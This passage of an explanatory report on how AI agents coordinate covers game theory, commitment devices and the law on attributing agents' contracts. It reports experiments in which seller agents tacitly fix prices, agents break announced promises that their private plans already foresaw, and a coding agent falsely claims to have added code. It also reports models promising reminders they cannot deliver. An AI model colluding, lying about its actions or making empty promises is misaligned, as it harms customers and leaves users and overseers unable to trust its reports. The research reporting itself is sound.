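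Self-interest alone doesn't explain this result. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that self-interested agents would have sustained the reserve if they had valued the next round at 95% of the current one, but the models behaved as if they cared much less about the future. Every group consisted of copies of one model, and no copy was patient enough to make up for the others. The experiment can't show whether a mixed group would have done better.

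Agents may also reject a solution they devised themselves. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) let five agents in a version of GovSim write fishing rules as short programs and vote on them. The agents wrote rules that would have saved the group, including some that expelled members, but then voted those rules down. More reasoning reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

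### When coordination is unwanted

Agents can also coordinate against other people's wishes. In Anthropic's pricing experiments, three to eight sellers with identical costs each tried to maximise their own profit. Even after Anthropic removed every direct channel between them, they used a public listings board to match prices to the penny. The sellers gained, but their customers would have preferred competition. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, similarity hurt the agents themselves. Although they could talk, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

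Using different models doesn't reliably prevent collusion on prices. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) finds that variety alone does not reduce collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a difference in model size sometimes strengthened it, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports that some agents kept prices high even when the cheapest seller would win the whole market. Sellers that reason differently can still keep prices high, because any of them can see a rival's price and copy it.

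The 2010 flash crash, which followed a very large automated sell order, is a precedent for different automated systems failing together. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues found in 2017 that high-frequency trading algorithms made the fall in prices worse by rushing to trade ahead of slower participants. The algorithms belonged to competing firms and weren't copies of one another, but they reacted to the same prices in similar ways and at similar speeds. Prices began to recover after an automatic five-second pause in futures trading. Hammond and colleagues cite Kirilenko's research in warning that errors which are tolerable in isolation can compound in a network.

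### When agents can see what others have done

Language models seem especially prone to following a crowd. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), agents' recommendations moved away from their independent judgements when they were shown which items others were recommending. The effect appeared larger than in a well-known experiment in which people chose songs, though the comparison is rough because the tasks differed. Models that reason before answering herded less than other models.

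Whether following others is harmful depends on what they are doing. Ilami and Heydari ran 1,080 episodes of six games, including the stag hunt described above, with ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B in each episode. They varied how many of the other agents' past choices each agent could see. The table shows the group's average total payoff when agents saw no one else's choices and when they saw everyone's.

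| Game | Saw no one's choices | Saw everyone's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Trying an unknown option that may beat a safe one | 1,823 | 2,031 |
| Picking numbers that must add up to a hidden target | −8,640 | −5,665 |
| Stag hunt | 2,082 | 2,408 |
| Contributing to a shared pool | 9,299 | 5,514 |
| Contributing to a project with a minimum total | 3,628 | 2,793 |
| El Farol, with room for six of ten | 192 | 125 |

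Seeing others' choices helped in the first two games, where copying spread useful discoveries or brought the group closer to its target. It made no clear difference in the stag hunt, where agents were already doing well, and it did harm in the last three games. Each token an agent put into the shared pool returned 5 tokens to the group but only 0.5 to that agent. Agents that could watch one another mostly copied low contributions.

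Even when agents couldn't see others' choices, the El Farol groups did badly compared with the roughly 821 that perfect coordination would have earned. With full visibility, they earned slightly less than the 128 they would have earned by all staying home every round. The agents were told in the prompt that going to the bar was usually the better choice, which may have added to the crowding.

In the three games where visibility did harm, the group's payoff also depended on who could see whom. With the number of links fixed, the worst arrangement was two close-knit clusters joined by a bridge, where the payoff was 13–33% lower than in the best arrangement. Ilami and Heydari suggest that each cluster reinforced its own bad habits and got too little information from the rest of the group to correct them.

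These results come from one small, old model and one congestion game. The traffic effect that Ezaki and colleagues found in GPT-6 Luna suggests that newer models can have the same problem. But agents can also learn facts from seeing others' choices. When the status report wrongly listed a server as down, showing Haiku agents the recent traffic reduced missed deadlines from 74% to 20% in one set-up, because they could see that a request to that server had succeeded. Operators may therefore do better to tell agents that a server works than to show every agent where the others went.

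### One model advising many people

In these experiments, each copy chose its own action, even if the others chose the same one. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when a model's provider deliberately chooses for all its clients. In its theory, clients follow the advice of the provider, which becomes the real player and tries to maximise their combined payoff.

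Suppose one provider advises 90% of the players in a prisoner's dilemma, another advises the other 10%, and players meet at random. Each player gets a penalty of 2 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets no penalty and the cooperator gets 5. The large provider tells its clients to cooperate because they mostly meet one another. The small provider's clients also mostly meet these cooperators, so it tells them to defect. The average penalty is 2.3 for a client of the large provider and 0.4 for a client of the small one.

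Clients can also benefit when their provider has a large share of the clients. In a three-player game where those who choose the majority option share a prize, the large provider's clients do better because they usually form the majority. Shaki and colleagues prove that shared advice can change the equilibria of a one-off game only if a provider advises more than one side of the same interaction. This can already happen in online advertising, where one platform may bid for several advertisers that want the same slot.

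A provider that chose for all ten freight companies could move them together, as a coordinator would. It could also advise rival sellers to keep their prices high. Advice that is best for its clients as a group may not be best for each of them. In the prisoner's dilemma, a single client of the large provider could reduce its expected cost from 2.3 to 0.4 by ignoring the advice and defecting.

Shaki and colleagues acknowledge that developers now generally train models to help each user separately, so copies of one model don't yet act as a single player. For example, four copies of one model, each looking after its own supply, ran down the energy reserve that a planner choosing for the whole group would have sustained.

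### Making similar agents act differently

Randomisation is the simplest way to make similar agents act differently. One method is to raise a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. Ballestero and colleagues found that this helped copies of a model differ when they needed to but made them worse at matching. Telling models to list many valid answers and choose one at random also helped them differ. Mori and Johnson favour making the final choice random instead of relying on randomness in the text that leads up to it.

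Even perfect randomisation wastes capacity. If ten agents each pick one of ten time slots at random, about 35% of the slots stay empty on average. Giving each agent its own slot would fill them all.

Agents may not need such detailed instructions. Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a number without explaining what it was for. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol or Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite spread across the servers and finished more jobs when everyone in a group had a different number than when all had the same one. The overall share of requests going to each server barely changed. The agents apparently used the numbers to divide the work.

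Different labels aren't always enough to make identical agents coordinate. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model collect coloured balls without communicating. In one version, an agent could take a ball only if the other agent chose a different one. At a temperature of zero, the pair never finished this task, even when one agent was called Leader and the other Follower. A higher temperature sometimes led them to choose different balls, but it hurt their performance in another version, where both had to choose the same ball. Asking each agent to predict its partner's choice also worked poorly. The predictions were over 90% accurate when the agents had to match but only about 30% accurate when they had to differ.

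Yuan and colleagues then told the agents to work out whether each target required them to join or split up, and to use their labels to decide who did what. Across the full set of tasks, this raised the success rate from 71.1%, for agents that predicted each other's choices, to 99.6%. It also raised the total catch and other gains in GovSim from 207 to 400. Agents can therefore keep the benefits of being similar if they have a shared rule for when to differ. If the agents have separate principals, though, someone has to assign the labels, and companies will compete for the best ones unless the labels rotate.

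With staggered timing, agents choose one after another, so each can see what the earlier ones have taken. This would have prevented the nine Haiku agents from all choosing the same server. It might also have reduced the duplicate branch names, since Anthropic's 30 agents had all started at once. However, staggering causes delay, gives an advantage to whichever agent goes first, and requires a common queue or clock.

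Using a variety of models has less predictable effects. Ballestero and colleagues found that pairs of different models agreed less often than pairs of copies, which helped when they had to differ and hurt when they had to match. In both cases, they still agreed more often than people. Variety may also bring in less cooperative agents. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models and found similar coordination scores but cooperation rates ranging from 1.5% to 71.5%. A group can even behave differently after one company upgrades its model, since cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano.

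Principals also have reasons to override these remedies. If 99 other agents each go to El Farol with probability 0.5, an agent that always goes will find the bar pleasant about 98% of the time. Its principal would therefore gain by switching off the randomiser. If every principal did this, all 100 agents would go to a bar with 60 seats.

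## What commitments do for coordination, and whether AI agents keep them

A principal that can switch off its agent's randomiser can also make the agent break a promise. The principal would often gain by doing so in the El Farol problem, but would usually lose in a stag hunt, because an agent that has persuaded the others to hunt stag does best by hunting stag too. A plain promise can therefore be enough for coordination in a stag hunt, as long as the others believe it and the agent can keep it.

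### When talk is enough

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it neither lowers the sender's payoff nor binds the sender. Suppose agent A tells agent B "I will hunt stag" in the 20/0/12 game. If B believes this and hunts stag, A gets 20 by keeping its word and 12 by breaking it. But in Skyrms's prisoner's dilemma, if B believes A's promise to cooperate and cooperates, A gets 3 by keeping its word and 4 by breaking it, so B has no reason to believe the promise.

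Even in a stag hunt, B has to consider whether A would say the same thing if it meant to hunt hare. The game theorist Robert Aumann raised this objection in 1990, using a stag hunt in which a hare hunter does better if the other player hunts stag. In that game, A wants B to hunt stag whatever A plans to do, so B learns nothing from A's message. In the 20/0/12 game, a hare hunter gets 12 either way, so A gains nothing by lying or by telling the truth. Talk then works only if agents tell the truth when they have no reason to lie. A freight company that profits slightly from a rival's failed move does have a reason to lie.

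Larger groups also need more reliable promises. Each of the ten freight companies has to be 94.5% sure that each of the others will keep its promise, so agents that keep their promises 90% of the time aren't reliable enough.

In experiments, talk has helped more than this theory would suggest. Madmoun and Lahlou, whose one-word messages brought almost full cooperation in a stag hunt, also tested messages in a game where agents contributed tokens to a shared pool and could punish one another. When the pool multiplied contributions by 1.6, messages raised the contribution rate from 48% to 71%, but the average payoff fell from 184 to 128 because other agents exploited and punished those that announced cooperation. With a multiplier of 4, every agent contributed everything and payoffs rose slightly. If four agents share such a pool equally, each gets back the full value of every token it contributes,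 so it loses nothing by keeping its promise.

Messages may also work in ways that have little to do with trust. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had pairs of small models play four games for ten rounds, with and without a one-sentence message before each round. Messages raised the share of rounds in which both agents cooperated by 26 to 30 percentage points in every game, including the prisoner's dilemma. Without messages, two of the four models had switched their choice in over 90% of rounds, which no sensible strategy would explain. Part of the benefit was that a message made an agent's own behaviour steadier. (Repetition could also have made some promises in the prisoner's dilemma worth keeping, since the agents didn't know when the game would end.)

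A single liar can undo the coordination that commitments make possible. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026), four agents each broadcast one word and then chose between a stag worth 10, which needed all four, and a hare worth 3. The researchers made one agent say "stag" and hunt hare in every round, so the others could never catch the stag. Those three chose stag 98% of the time in the first round and 43% in the second. Agents from model families that mostly kept hunting stag earned 0.45 per round, compared with 2.42 for agents from families that mostly switched to hare.

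Coordination can fail even when no agent lies, if the agents know that they can't see everyone's messages. When El Mir and colleagues told four agents that each could see only its two neighbours' messages, all four hunted stag in 5% of rounds, compared with 70% when everyone could see every message. When the researchers hid the same messages without telling the agents, all four hunted stag in every round. They also didn't tell these agents how many players there were, so the agents may not have realised that anyone's promise was missing. Knowing that a promise is missing seems to harm coordination more than the lack of the promise itself.

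### Whether agents keep their word

Agents keep promises much more often in games where they benefit from keeping them. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of five agents in six games. In each of ten rounds, the agents planned privately, announced an action and then chose one. In a version of the minimum-effort game, where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort, Claude Opus 4.6 kept its word in all 1,000 of its decisions, and GPT-5.2 broke its word in 15% of its decisions. In a game where the agents split a restaurant bill and each gained by ordering the expensive dish, GPT-5.2 broke its word 97% of the time. In the games with the most broken promises, over 90% of the breaches were already described in the private plan.

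Honesty in the minimum-effort game also improved with experience. GPT-5.2 broke 57% of its announcements in the first round and 11% in the last. Even that final rate is too high for the freight companies, because if nine agents each keep their word 89% of the time, independently, all nine do so only 35% of the time.

Agents running on different models may also disagree about what a promise means. In the restaurant game, a lone Llama-4-Maverick agent acted as though the announcements of four Claude agents were commitments, and ordered the cheap dish when they said they would. The Claude agents took advantage of this and earned 2.62 per round, while the Llama agent earned 0.02. Shi and colleagues found much smaller gaps in the minimum-effort game, where an agent that lies about its effort doesn't gain at the expense of those who believed it.

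In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), nine models broke 56.6% of the public promises that the experimenters had written for them. The promises covered every possible combination, so an agent might have "promised" full effort in a group where everyone else had announced none. Breaking a promise like that is sensible and often harmless, so the figure is a poor guide to how often models would break promises of their own. It is more worrying that in most of the breaches, the model's reasoning barely mentioned that it had announced something different.

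Coding agents break promises even when they are working towards the same finished program and, unlike the agents in these games, have little to gain from doing so. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave two agents different features to add to the same software. Each agent worked on its own copy and could message the other at any time, and a program then merged and tested their changes. On average, pairs succeeded about 30% less often than one agent that built both features. Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25% of tasks, about half the rate of a single agent. In a smaller test with 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 30% with four.

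The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which reduced conflicting edits but didn't significantly affect their success. To find out why, Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs. They attributed 42% to agents that carried on as if they hadn't heard what their partner was doing, 32% to commitments that agents failed to keep or that partners couldn't check, and 26% to poor communication, such as unanswered questions. In one run, an agent promised to insert a check at lines 100–104 and later reported that it had, but the check wasn't in the merged program. Its partner couldn't see the other copy of the code, so it had to trust the report.

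Fifty runs is a small sample, and the models date from 2025, before Anthropic's newer models learned to merge most of their work in large swarms. Still, agents in the successful runs made promises specific enough for a partner to rely on, such as naming the lines each would edit, and this suggests a remedy. When a pair's first message contained a plan, their edits conflicted 29% of the time, compared with 52% otherwise.

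### Promises that an agent has no means to keep

An agent may also make a promise it could never have kept. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines an empty commitment as a promise to act after the current turn that nothing in the agent's tools or runtime can carry out. A turn is everything the agent does between receiving a message and handing back control. For example, a freight agent might have no scheduler and run only when somebody writes to it. If it says "we will switch at midnight on Sunday", the commitment is empty because the agent will not be running then.

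Tang and colleagues divide these promises by what is missing. In a capability failure, the agent has no tool for the job, as when it offers to email a summary without access to email. In a temporal failure, it would have to act at a time when it isn't running. In an agentive failure, it promises that someone else will act, such as a colleague who will call back, but has no way to pass on the request. They count two related faults separately. In a false action claim, the agent says it did something it never did. In an unanchored promise, the agent could have kept its word by calling a tool at once, such as a scheduler, but didn't.

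To measure how common these faults are, the researchers sent 293 requests such as "remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning" to four open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters. The models had no tools and no information about when they would run. Of their replies, 37.2% contained an empty commitment and another 8.7% contained a false action claim, for a total failure rate of 45.9%. OpenAI's much more capable GPT-6.1 Sol failed only 4.4% of the time. It avoided failure mostly by admitting that it couldn't do what the user asked.

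The exact rates are uncertain. More than half of the requests came from handwritten templates, and the open models failed less often on requests from real voice-assistant data (26%). GPT-6.1 Sol graded all the replies, including its own, and people who checked a sample found its grading somewhat harsh. Correcting for this could lower the open models' rate to about 31%. The promises were made to users, so the study doesn't measure how often agents make empty promises to one another, but another company's agent would be even less likely than a user to know what tools the promising agent has.

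Telling the open models when they could run reduced their failure rate from 45.9% to 25%. But when they had a scheduler, this made no difference, and they still sometimes promised a reminder without setting one. Strict instructions to schedule the action or refuse worked better but made the models refuse some reminders they could have set. Checking each reply and rewriting the bad ones removed most failures, at least according to the same automatic checker.

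### Making a promise costly to break

A penalty can't give an agent a scheduler, though it gives the company behind the agent a reason to install one. For an agent that is able to keep its promise, a penalty changes the game directly. Suppose a company that promises to hunt stag pays a deposit d and forfeits it if its agent hunts hare. If S is the chance that enough others join, stag is still worth 20S on average, but hare is now worth 12 − d. Stag is therefore the better choice if

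S ≥ (12 − d)/20.

Without a deposit, an agent does better hunting stag only if the probability that the other player hunts stag is above 0.6. A deposit of 4 lowers this threshold to 0.4, so an agent that considers the other player equally likely to choose either option will now hunt stag. If the deposit is above 12, hunting hare has a negative payoff, and stag is best whatever the other player does.

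A deposit of 4 from each player also reverses risk dominance in the two-player game. A player who deviates alone now loses 12 from the stag equilibrium and 8 from the hare equilibrium. The products of the two players' losses are therefore 144 for stag and 64 for hare, the reverse of their values without deposits. Any deposit above 2 makes stag risk-dominant for two players.

Small deposits help much less in large groups where every agent must cooperate. The table shows how confident an agent must be that each of the others will cooperate, if they choose independently.

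| Deposit | Chance of success needed | Confidence in each other agent, group of 10 | Confidence in each other agent, group of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.945 | 0.995 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.903 | 0.991 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.836 | 0.984 |
| above 12 | none | none | none |

These figures leave out how a deposit changes everyone else's expectations. If ten companies can all see that the others have deposited 13, each can be almost certain that the other nine will move. A smaller deposit has a weaker effect of the same kind. In the global game, where ten companies had slightly different estimates of the value of staying, they moved only if staying was worth less than 2. A publicly known deposit of just over 10 would lower the actual value of staying from 12 to below that cutoff.

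It is hard to get anyone to pay first. A company that deposits 13 while the others are still deciding has to move or lose the money. If the others then stay, it gets 0 when it could have had 12. In a two-player game this risk is small, because the second player can see the deposit and does best by joining. With ten companies, the first to pay relies on nine others to follow, which is the same problem the deposit was supposed to solve.

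### Contracts that bind only if everyone signs

An assurance contract removes this risk by making every promise depend on the others. The ten companies could agree that if all of them sign by Friday, each must move on Sunday or pay 13. If any signature is missing, nobody has to move or pay. Signing therefore carries no risk, whatever the others do, as with the coordinator that moves all ten companies or none.

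Here, though, the companies keep control of their own agents, so the contract needs a penalty to stop anyone from backing out between Friday and Sunday. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes ordinary legal contracts as conditional commitments, since each party commits itself only if the other does. According to the same paper, sellers can use conditional commitments against their customers. If every shop promises to match its competitors' prices, none can win business by cutting its own, and all can charge what a monopolist would.

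Unlike talk, such a contract also works in a prisoner's dilemma. In Skyrms's version, a player who signs a contract to cooperate gets 3 if the other player also signs and 2 otherwise, while a player who refuses always gets 2.

Signing is free of risk only if it costs nothing. If legal fees come to 0.5 per company, signing is worthwhile when the chance that all the others will sign is at least 0.5/8, or about 6%. A company therefore needs to be about 73% confident in each of the other nine, compared with 94.5% without a contract. Refusing also remains a weak equilibrium, because a company that expects two others to refuse gains nothing by signing.

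Requiring unanimity lets any company block the deal, including one that would rather keep its old software. If the project needs only 60 of 100 agents, the contract can take effect at 60 signatures, so one reluctant company can no longer block it. This works well when outsiders get nothing from the project. When outsiders benefit anyway, as with cleaner air, each company has a reason to hold back and let others sign.

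### Conditional commitment by program

Software agents could make the same kind of conditional promise without a contract. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a game in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition of a program equilibrium as a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

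For the stag hunt, one such program is "if the other program's code is identical to mine, hunt stag; otherwise, hunt hare". Two players who both submit it get 20 each. If one of them submits anything else, the other's program hunts hare, and the player who switched gets at most 12. A player who submits this program never hunts stag alone and gets 12 against any other program, so they do at least as well as by always hunting hare.

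Joint stag hunting was already an equilibrium of the original game, so here the program only removes the risk. In the prisoner's dilemma it creates a new equilibrium, because two matching programs get 3 each, while a program that always defects is met with defection and gets 2.

The weakness is that the two programs have to match exactly. As *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents (2016)* points out, adding a comment to one of them makes them defect against each other, even though a comment doesn't change what a program does. Ten freight companies would be very unlikely to write identical code by chance, so they would have to agree on a text first. That is also a coordination problem, but a safer one, because companies that fail to match still get 12.

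Caspar Oesterheld published a repair in 2019 that depends on what the other program does, not how it is written. With a small probability ε, his program hunts stag immediately. Otherwise it runs the other program and copies the result. If both players use it, A's program runs B's, which may run A's again, and so on. Without ε, this could go on forever. With ε = 0.05, the chain ends after about 20 runs on average. The last program in the chain hunts stag and each program above it copies that choice, so both players hunt stag even if they wrote their code differently. Against a program that always hunts hare, Oesterheld's program hunts stag alone 5% of the time, which lowers its average payoff by 0.6.

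The method breaks down with more than two players, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) explain in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. If each program has to simulate two others, each run starts nearly two more on average, so the process may never end. They solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. The sequence determines how many levels of simulation to run, and each simulated program gets a shorter sequence than the program that started it, so the process has to stop. They proved that such programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives every player more than the others could hold it down to. The freight companies' joint move qualifies because it gives each company more than the 12 it can always secure by staying. Without the shared random numbers, simulation can't sustain every such outcome.

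Programs can also avoid exact matching by using proofs. A program can search for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will hunt stag. It hunts stag if it finds one and hare if it doesn't. Two such programs can both end up hunting stag, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. If there is a short enough proof of the statement "both programs hunt stag", both searches will find it and both programs will hunt stag, so the statement will be true. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, says roughly that if a system can prove that a statement is true if it is provable, then the system can prove the statement. So the proof exists, and both programs find it. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that this works for programs with limited search, provided the limit is high enough, and Duclaux and colleagues have since checked the argument by computer in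 the proof language Lean.

The proof-based program is also harder to exploit than Oesterheld's, because it never hunts stag unless it has proved that the other will. But Cooper and colleagues note that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network. *Math for AI safety (2026)* reports that supporters of simulation consider it more robust for such reasons. Simulation also has a practical drawback, since a freight company would have to let nine competitors run its agent, including any confidential instructions. The companies might do better to let a short script that everyone can read make this one decision, instead of their language models.

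Partial information may still help. When Duclaux and colleagues let programs in a prisoner's dilemma learn more about each other, the programs cooperated more.

### Experiments with contracts and mediators

Researchers tested formal contracts on learning agents before language-model agents were common. In *Get It in Writing* (2022), Phillip Christoffersen, Andreas Haupt and Dylan Hadfield-Menell let agents trained by trial and error agree to binding transfers of reward, such as a fine for polluting. They proved that if agents can observe everything relevant and have a rich enough choice of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises the group's total reward. In such an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy, from any point the game could reach. Their agents learned to cooperate in games including a stag hunt.

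In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared contracts with other remedies among six language models, using four games in which selfish play leads to a bad result, such as the prisoner's dilemma. In the contract version, each agent proposed a set of payments that depended on the players' actions. The agents voted on which proposal to use, then could accept or reject the winner. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. If a contract makes a lone defector pay the cooperator 2, the defector ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2, so each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other player does.

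In the mediator version, the agents voted on a public plan for a third party, the mediator, that would act for any agent that delegated its decision. Under a good plan, the mediator cooperates if every agent has delegated and defects otherwise, much like an assurance contract. The table shows what share of the gain from full cooperation the agents achieved, and the last column gives the result after simulating users switching to the models that earned most.

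| Remedy | Six models mixed equally | After users switch to the best earners |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with a new partner each round | 23–32% | not tested |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | nearly 100% |

Tewolde and colleagues proved that cooperation can be an equilibrium under nearly all of these remedies, so theory alone would not have predicted such large differences. They also point out that universal defection remains an equilibrium under each one, so the agents still had to find the cooperative equilibrium. Contracts and mediators seem to have made that easier. Their advantage over repeated play disappeared once the weaker models had dropped out.

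Contracts were less successful at sharing the gains. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114% of what it would have received from full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 56%, partly because it was too generous. A principal whose agent negotiates badly could therefore lose from a contract that benefits the group.

The researchers also ran a stag hunt as a check. Without a remedy, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 often failed to choose stag. Contracts worked best in the other four games, but here they were the only remedy that didn't solve the problem for GPT-4o and the small model Qwen3-30B. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that contracts were too complicated for these models. Players in a stag hunt need only reassurance that the others will choose stag, so a simpler remedy may serve weaker agents better than negotiating payments.

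These games had two or three players, and the researchers' software carried out every contract perfectly. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies (2026)* studies a more realistic setting, a simulated marketplace with sanctions, a court and deliberate attackers.

### What each device needs from outside

Outside a simulation, someone has to do the work that the researchers' software did. The amount of help differs between devices.

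| Device | What it needs from outside |
|---|---|
| Plain promise | A channel that reaches everyone, and ideally a record of who kept their word |
| Deposit | Someone to hold the money and someone to verify who moved |
| Assurance contract | A trusted count of signatures, verification, and a court or deposit to make violators pay |
| Matching programs | A guarantee that the code on display is the code that acts |
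| Simulation | The same guarantee, permission to run the others' code and, for larger groups, shared random numbers |
| Proof | The same guarantee, and code simple enough to reason about |
| Mediator | A trusted third party, and principals who can't take back control halfway |

Programs remove the need for a court only if the guarantee about the code holds. A company could publish a script that commits it to moving and then run a different one on Sunday, or run the published script but disconnect it from the booking system. Either somebody independent has to check the machine, or the company has to pay if it cheats, which again requires the deposit and the court.

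Verification also determines how large a deposit has to be. If a company that breaks its promise is caught with probability c, it expects to lose cd, and the condition for hunting stag becomes S ≥ (12 − cd)/20. When the verifier catches half of all violations, the deposit has to exceed 24 to have the same effect as a deposit above 12 when every violation is caught. With a deposit of 25, a verifier that wrongly reports 4% of honest companies costs each of them 1 on average, out of a gain of 8. Agents can make enforceable promises about some things and not others, because it is easy to check from an agent's messages whether it has switched protocols, but much harder to check whether it has "made reasonable efforts" to switch.

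A bank, a platform or a smart contract (a program on a blockchain that releases funds under fixed conditions) may hold the money. The deposit works only if losing it matters to whoever decides. An agent instructed to protect its company's money will take a deposit of 13 into account. If the agent ignores costs, the deposit will influence only the company, which can correct the agent if it notices the problem before Sunday.

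## The view that a commitment always belongs to a person or company

Suppose a freight company's agent signs the contract under which each company must move on Sunday or pay 13. The penalty will reassure the other nine companies only if they expect somebody to pay it. On one view, the payer is always a person or a company. The agent can negotiate the promise, send it and carry it out, but the promise belongs to the company, just as a deal an employee negotiates belongs to the employer.

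### Why somebody has to answer

An AI agent today owns nothing, and no court can order it to pay. If the promise were the agent's alone, no one could collect the penalty for breaking it, and each company would again need to be 94.5% confident in each of the others. Threatening to shut the agent down wouldn't help much, since its operator could start an identical copy a minute later. Riedl and Desai (2025) point out in *AI Agents and the Law* that human agents who misbehave can face financial and even criminal penalties, while software agents can't.

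Doubt about who will be held responsible for a promise weakens it, just as imperfect verification does. If a court would hold a company to its agent's signature only 60% of the time, the expected penalty falls from 13 to 7.8. A company would then need about 84% confidence in each of the other nine before it should move.

The company is also in the best position to prevent a broken promise, because it chose the agent and wrote its instructions.

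Riedl and Desai add that trade through agents would almost vanish if principals could keep the good deals and disown the bad ones. For example, a freight company's agent might book a loading slot for $90. If the market price rises to $120, the company keeps the booking. If the price falls to $60, the company blames the agent and books again at $60. The warehouse loses when the price rises and gains nothing when it falls, so it would have no good reason to deal with the agent.

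This view depends on agents having no property of their own. That is a legal rule, and people who want agents to hold their own commitments propose to change it. The view doesn't depend on how intelligent the agent is, because even a brilliant negotiator can work for someone else.

### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a freight company rents an agent from a software provider and tells it to book 20 loading slots for next month at no more than $100 each. The agent finds a warehouse that also uses an agent, and the two agents settle on $90 a slot, or $1,800 in total. Nobody at the freight company or the warehouse reads the messages.

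| Step | Who owes what |
|---|---|
| The freight company instructs its agent | Nobody owes the warehouse anything yet |
| The freight agent asks for prices | Still nothing |
| The warehouse agent offers 20 slots for $1,800 | The warehouse company will owe the slots if the other side accepts in time |
| The freight agent accepts | The freight company owes $1,800 and the warehouse company owes 20 slots |
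| The warehouse agent gives five of the slots to another customer | The warehouse company owes the freight company compensation |

Neither the agents nor the software provider owes anything at any step. If a software fault caused the freight agent to book the wrong month, the freight company would still have to settle with the warehouse. It might then have a separate claim against the provider, depending on their contract.

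Attribution also gives some value to a promise the agent could never have kept. If the warehouse's agent had no access to the booking system, it could not have reserved the slots it offered, but the warehouse company would still have to find them or pay for failing to do so.

Money doesn't always make up for a failure of coordination, though. If one freight company breaks its promise to move, the other nine each get 0 instead of 20. A penalty of 13 shared among them gives each about 1.4. Compensating them fully would take 180, which a small company may not have. The penalty makes a breach unlikely, but does little for the victims if one happens.

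### What the law provides

Much of the US law on this comes from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute completed in 1999 and since adopted by nearly every state. Section 9 attributes an electronic record or signature to a person if it was that person's act, which includes acts carried out through the person's software. If a company's computer automatically orders more stock when supplies run low, the company has placed the order, as if an employee had typed it.

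Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The drafters reasoned that the necessary intention came from programming and using the machine. They also foresaw software that would learn from experience and act autonomously, and expected courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent if it arrived.

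The United Nations adopted a convention on international electronic contracts in 2005. Article 12 allows courts to enforce contracts made by automated systems even if no person reviewed the systems' individual actions, according to a summary by UNCITRAL (2005), the UN's commission on trade law. The convention was in force in only 18 states by mid-2024, though more than 30 had enacted its main provisions.

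These rules establish that a contract between two programs can be valid, but they are less helpful when a program does something its user never expected. UNCITRAL addressed that problem in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024. The Model Law has no force until a legislature enacts it, but it is the most detailed international text on the question.

Article 7 lets the parties agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out. UNCITRAL's guide to the law (2025) lists facts that can help identify this person, such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The person need not have known what the system was doing, and an unexpected result alone does not prevent attribution.

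The guide describes automated systems as tools "with no independent will or legal personality". The drafters avoided the word "decision" in one article, in case it implied that a system had a will of its own. They also separated attribution from liability. Article 7 identifies the person behind an action, and other law, such as the law of mistake, determines what that person owes.

The optional article 8 prevents the other party from relying on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it. Suppose the freight agent agrees to pay $9,000 for a slot when everyone else pays about $90. The warehouse should have realised that something was wrong, so it couldn't enforce the price. If the agent agreed to $110, the warehouse could probably enforce that price, because it had no reason to suspect that the company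 had set a limit of $100.

Newer rules also make it harder to blame an automated system. Under Article 10 of the Model Law, a party that breaks a legal rule can't escape the consequences just because it used such a system. Since January 2026, a California statute, AB 316, has similarly barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

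The European Law Institute, which drafts proposals for law reform, adopted model rules on consumers' digital assistants in 2025. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms that businesses could put in their contracts. The institute had not approved the May 2026 draft.

### A tool, or an agent with limited authority

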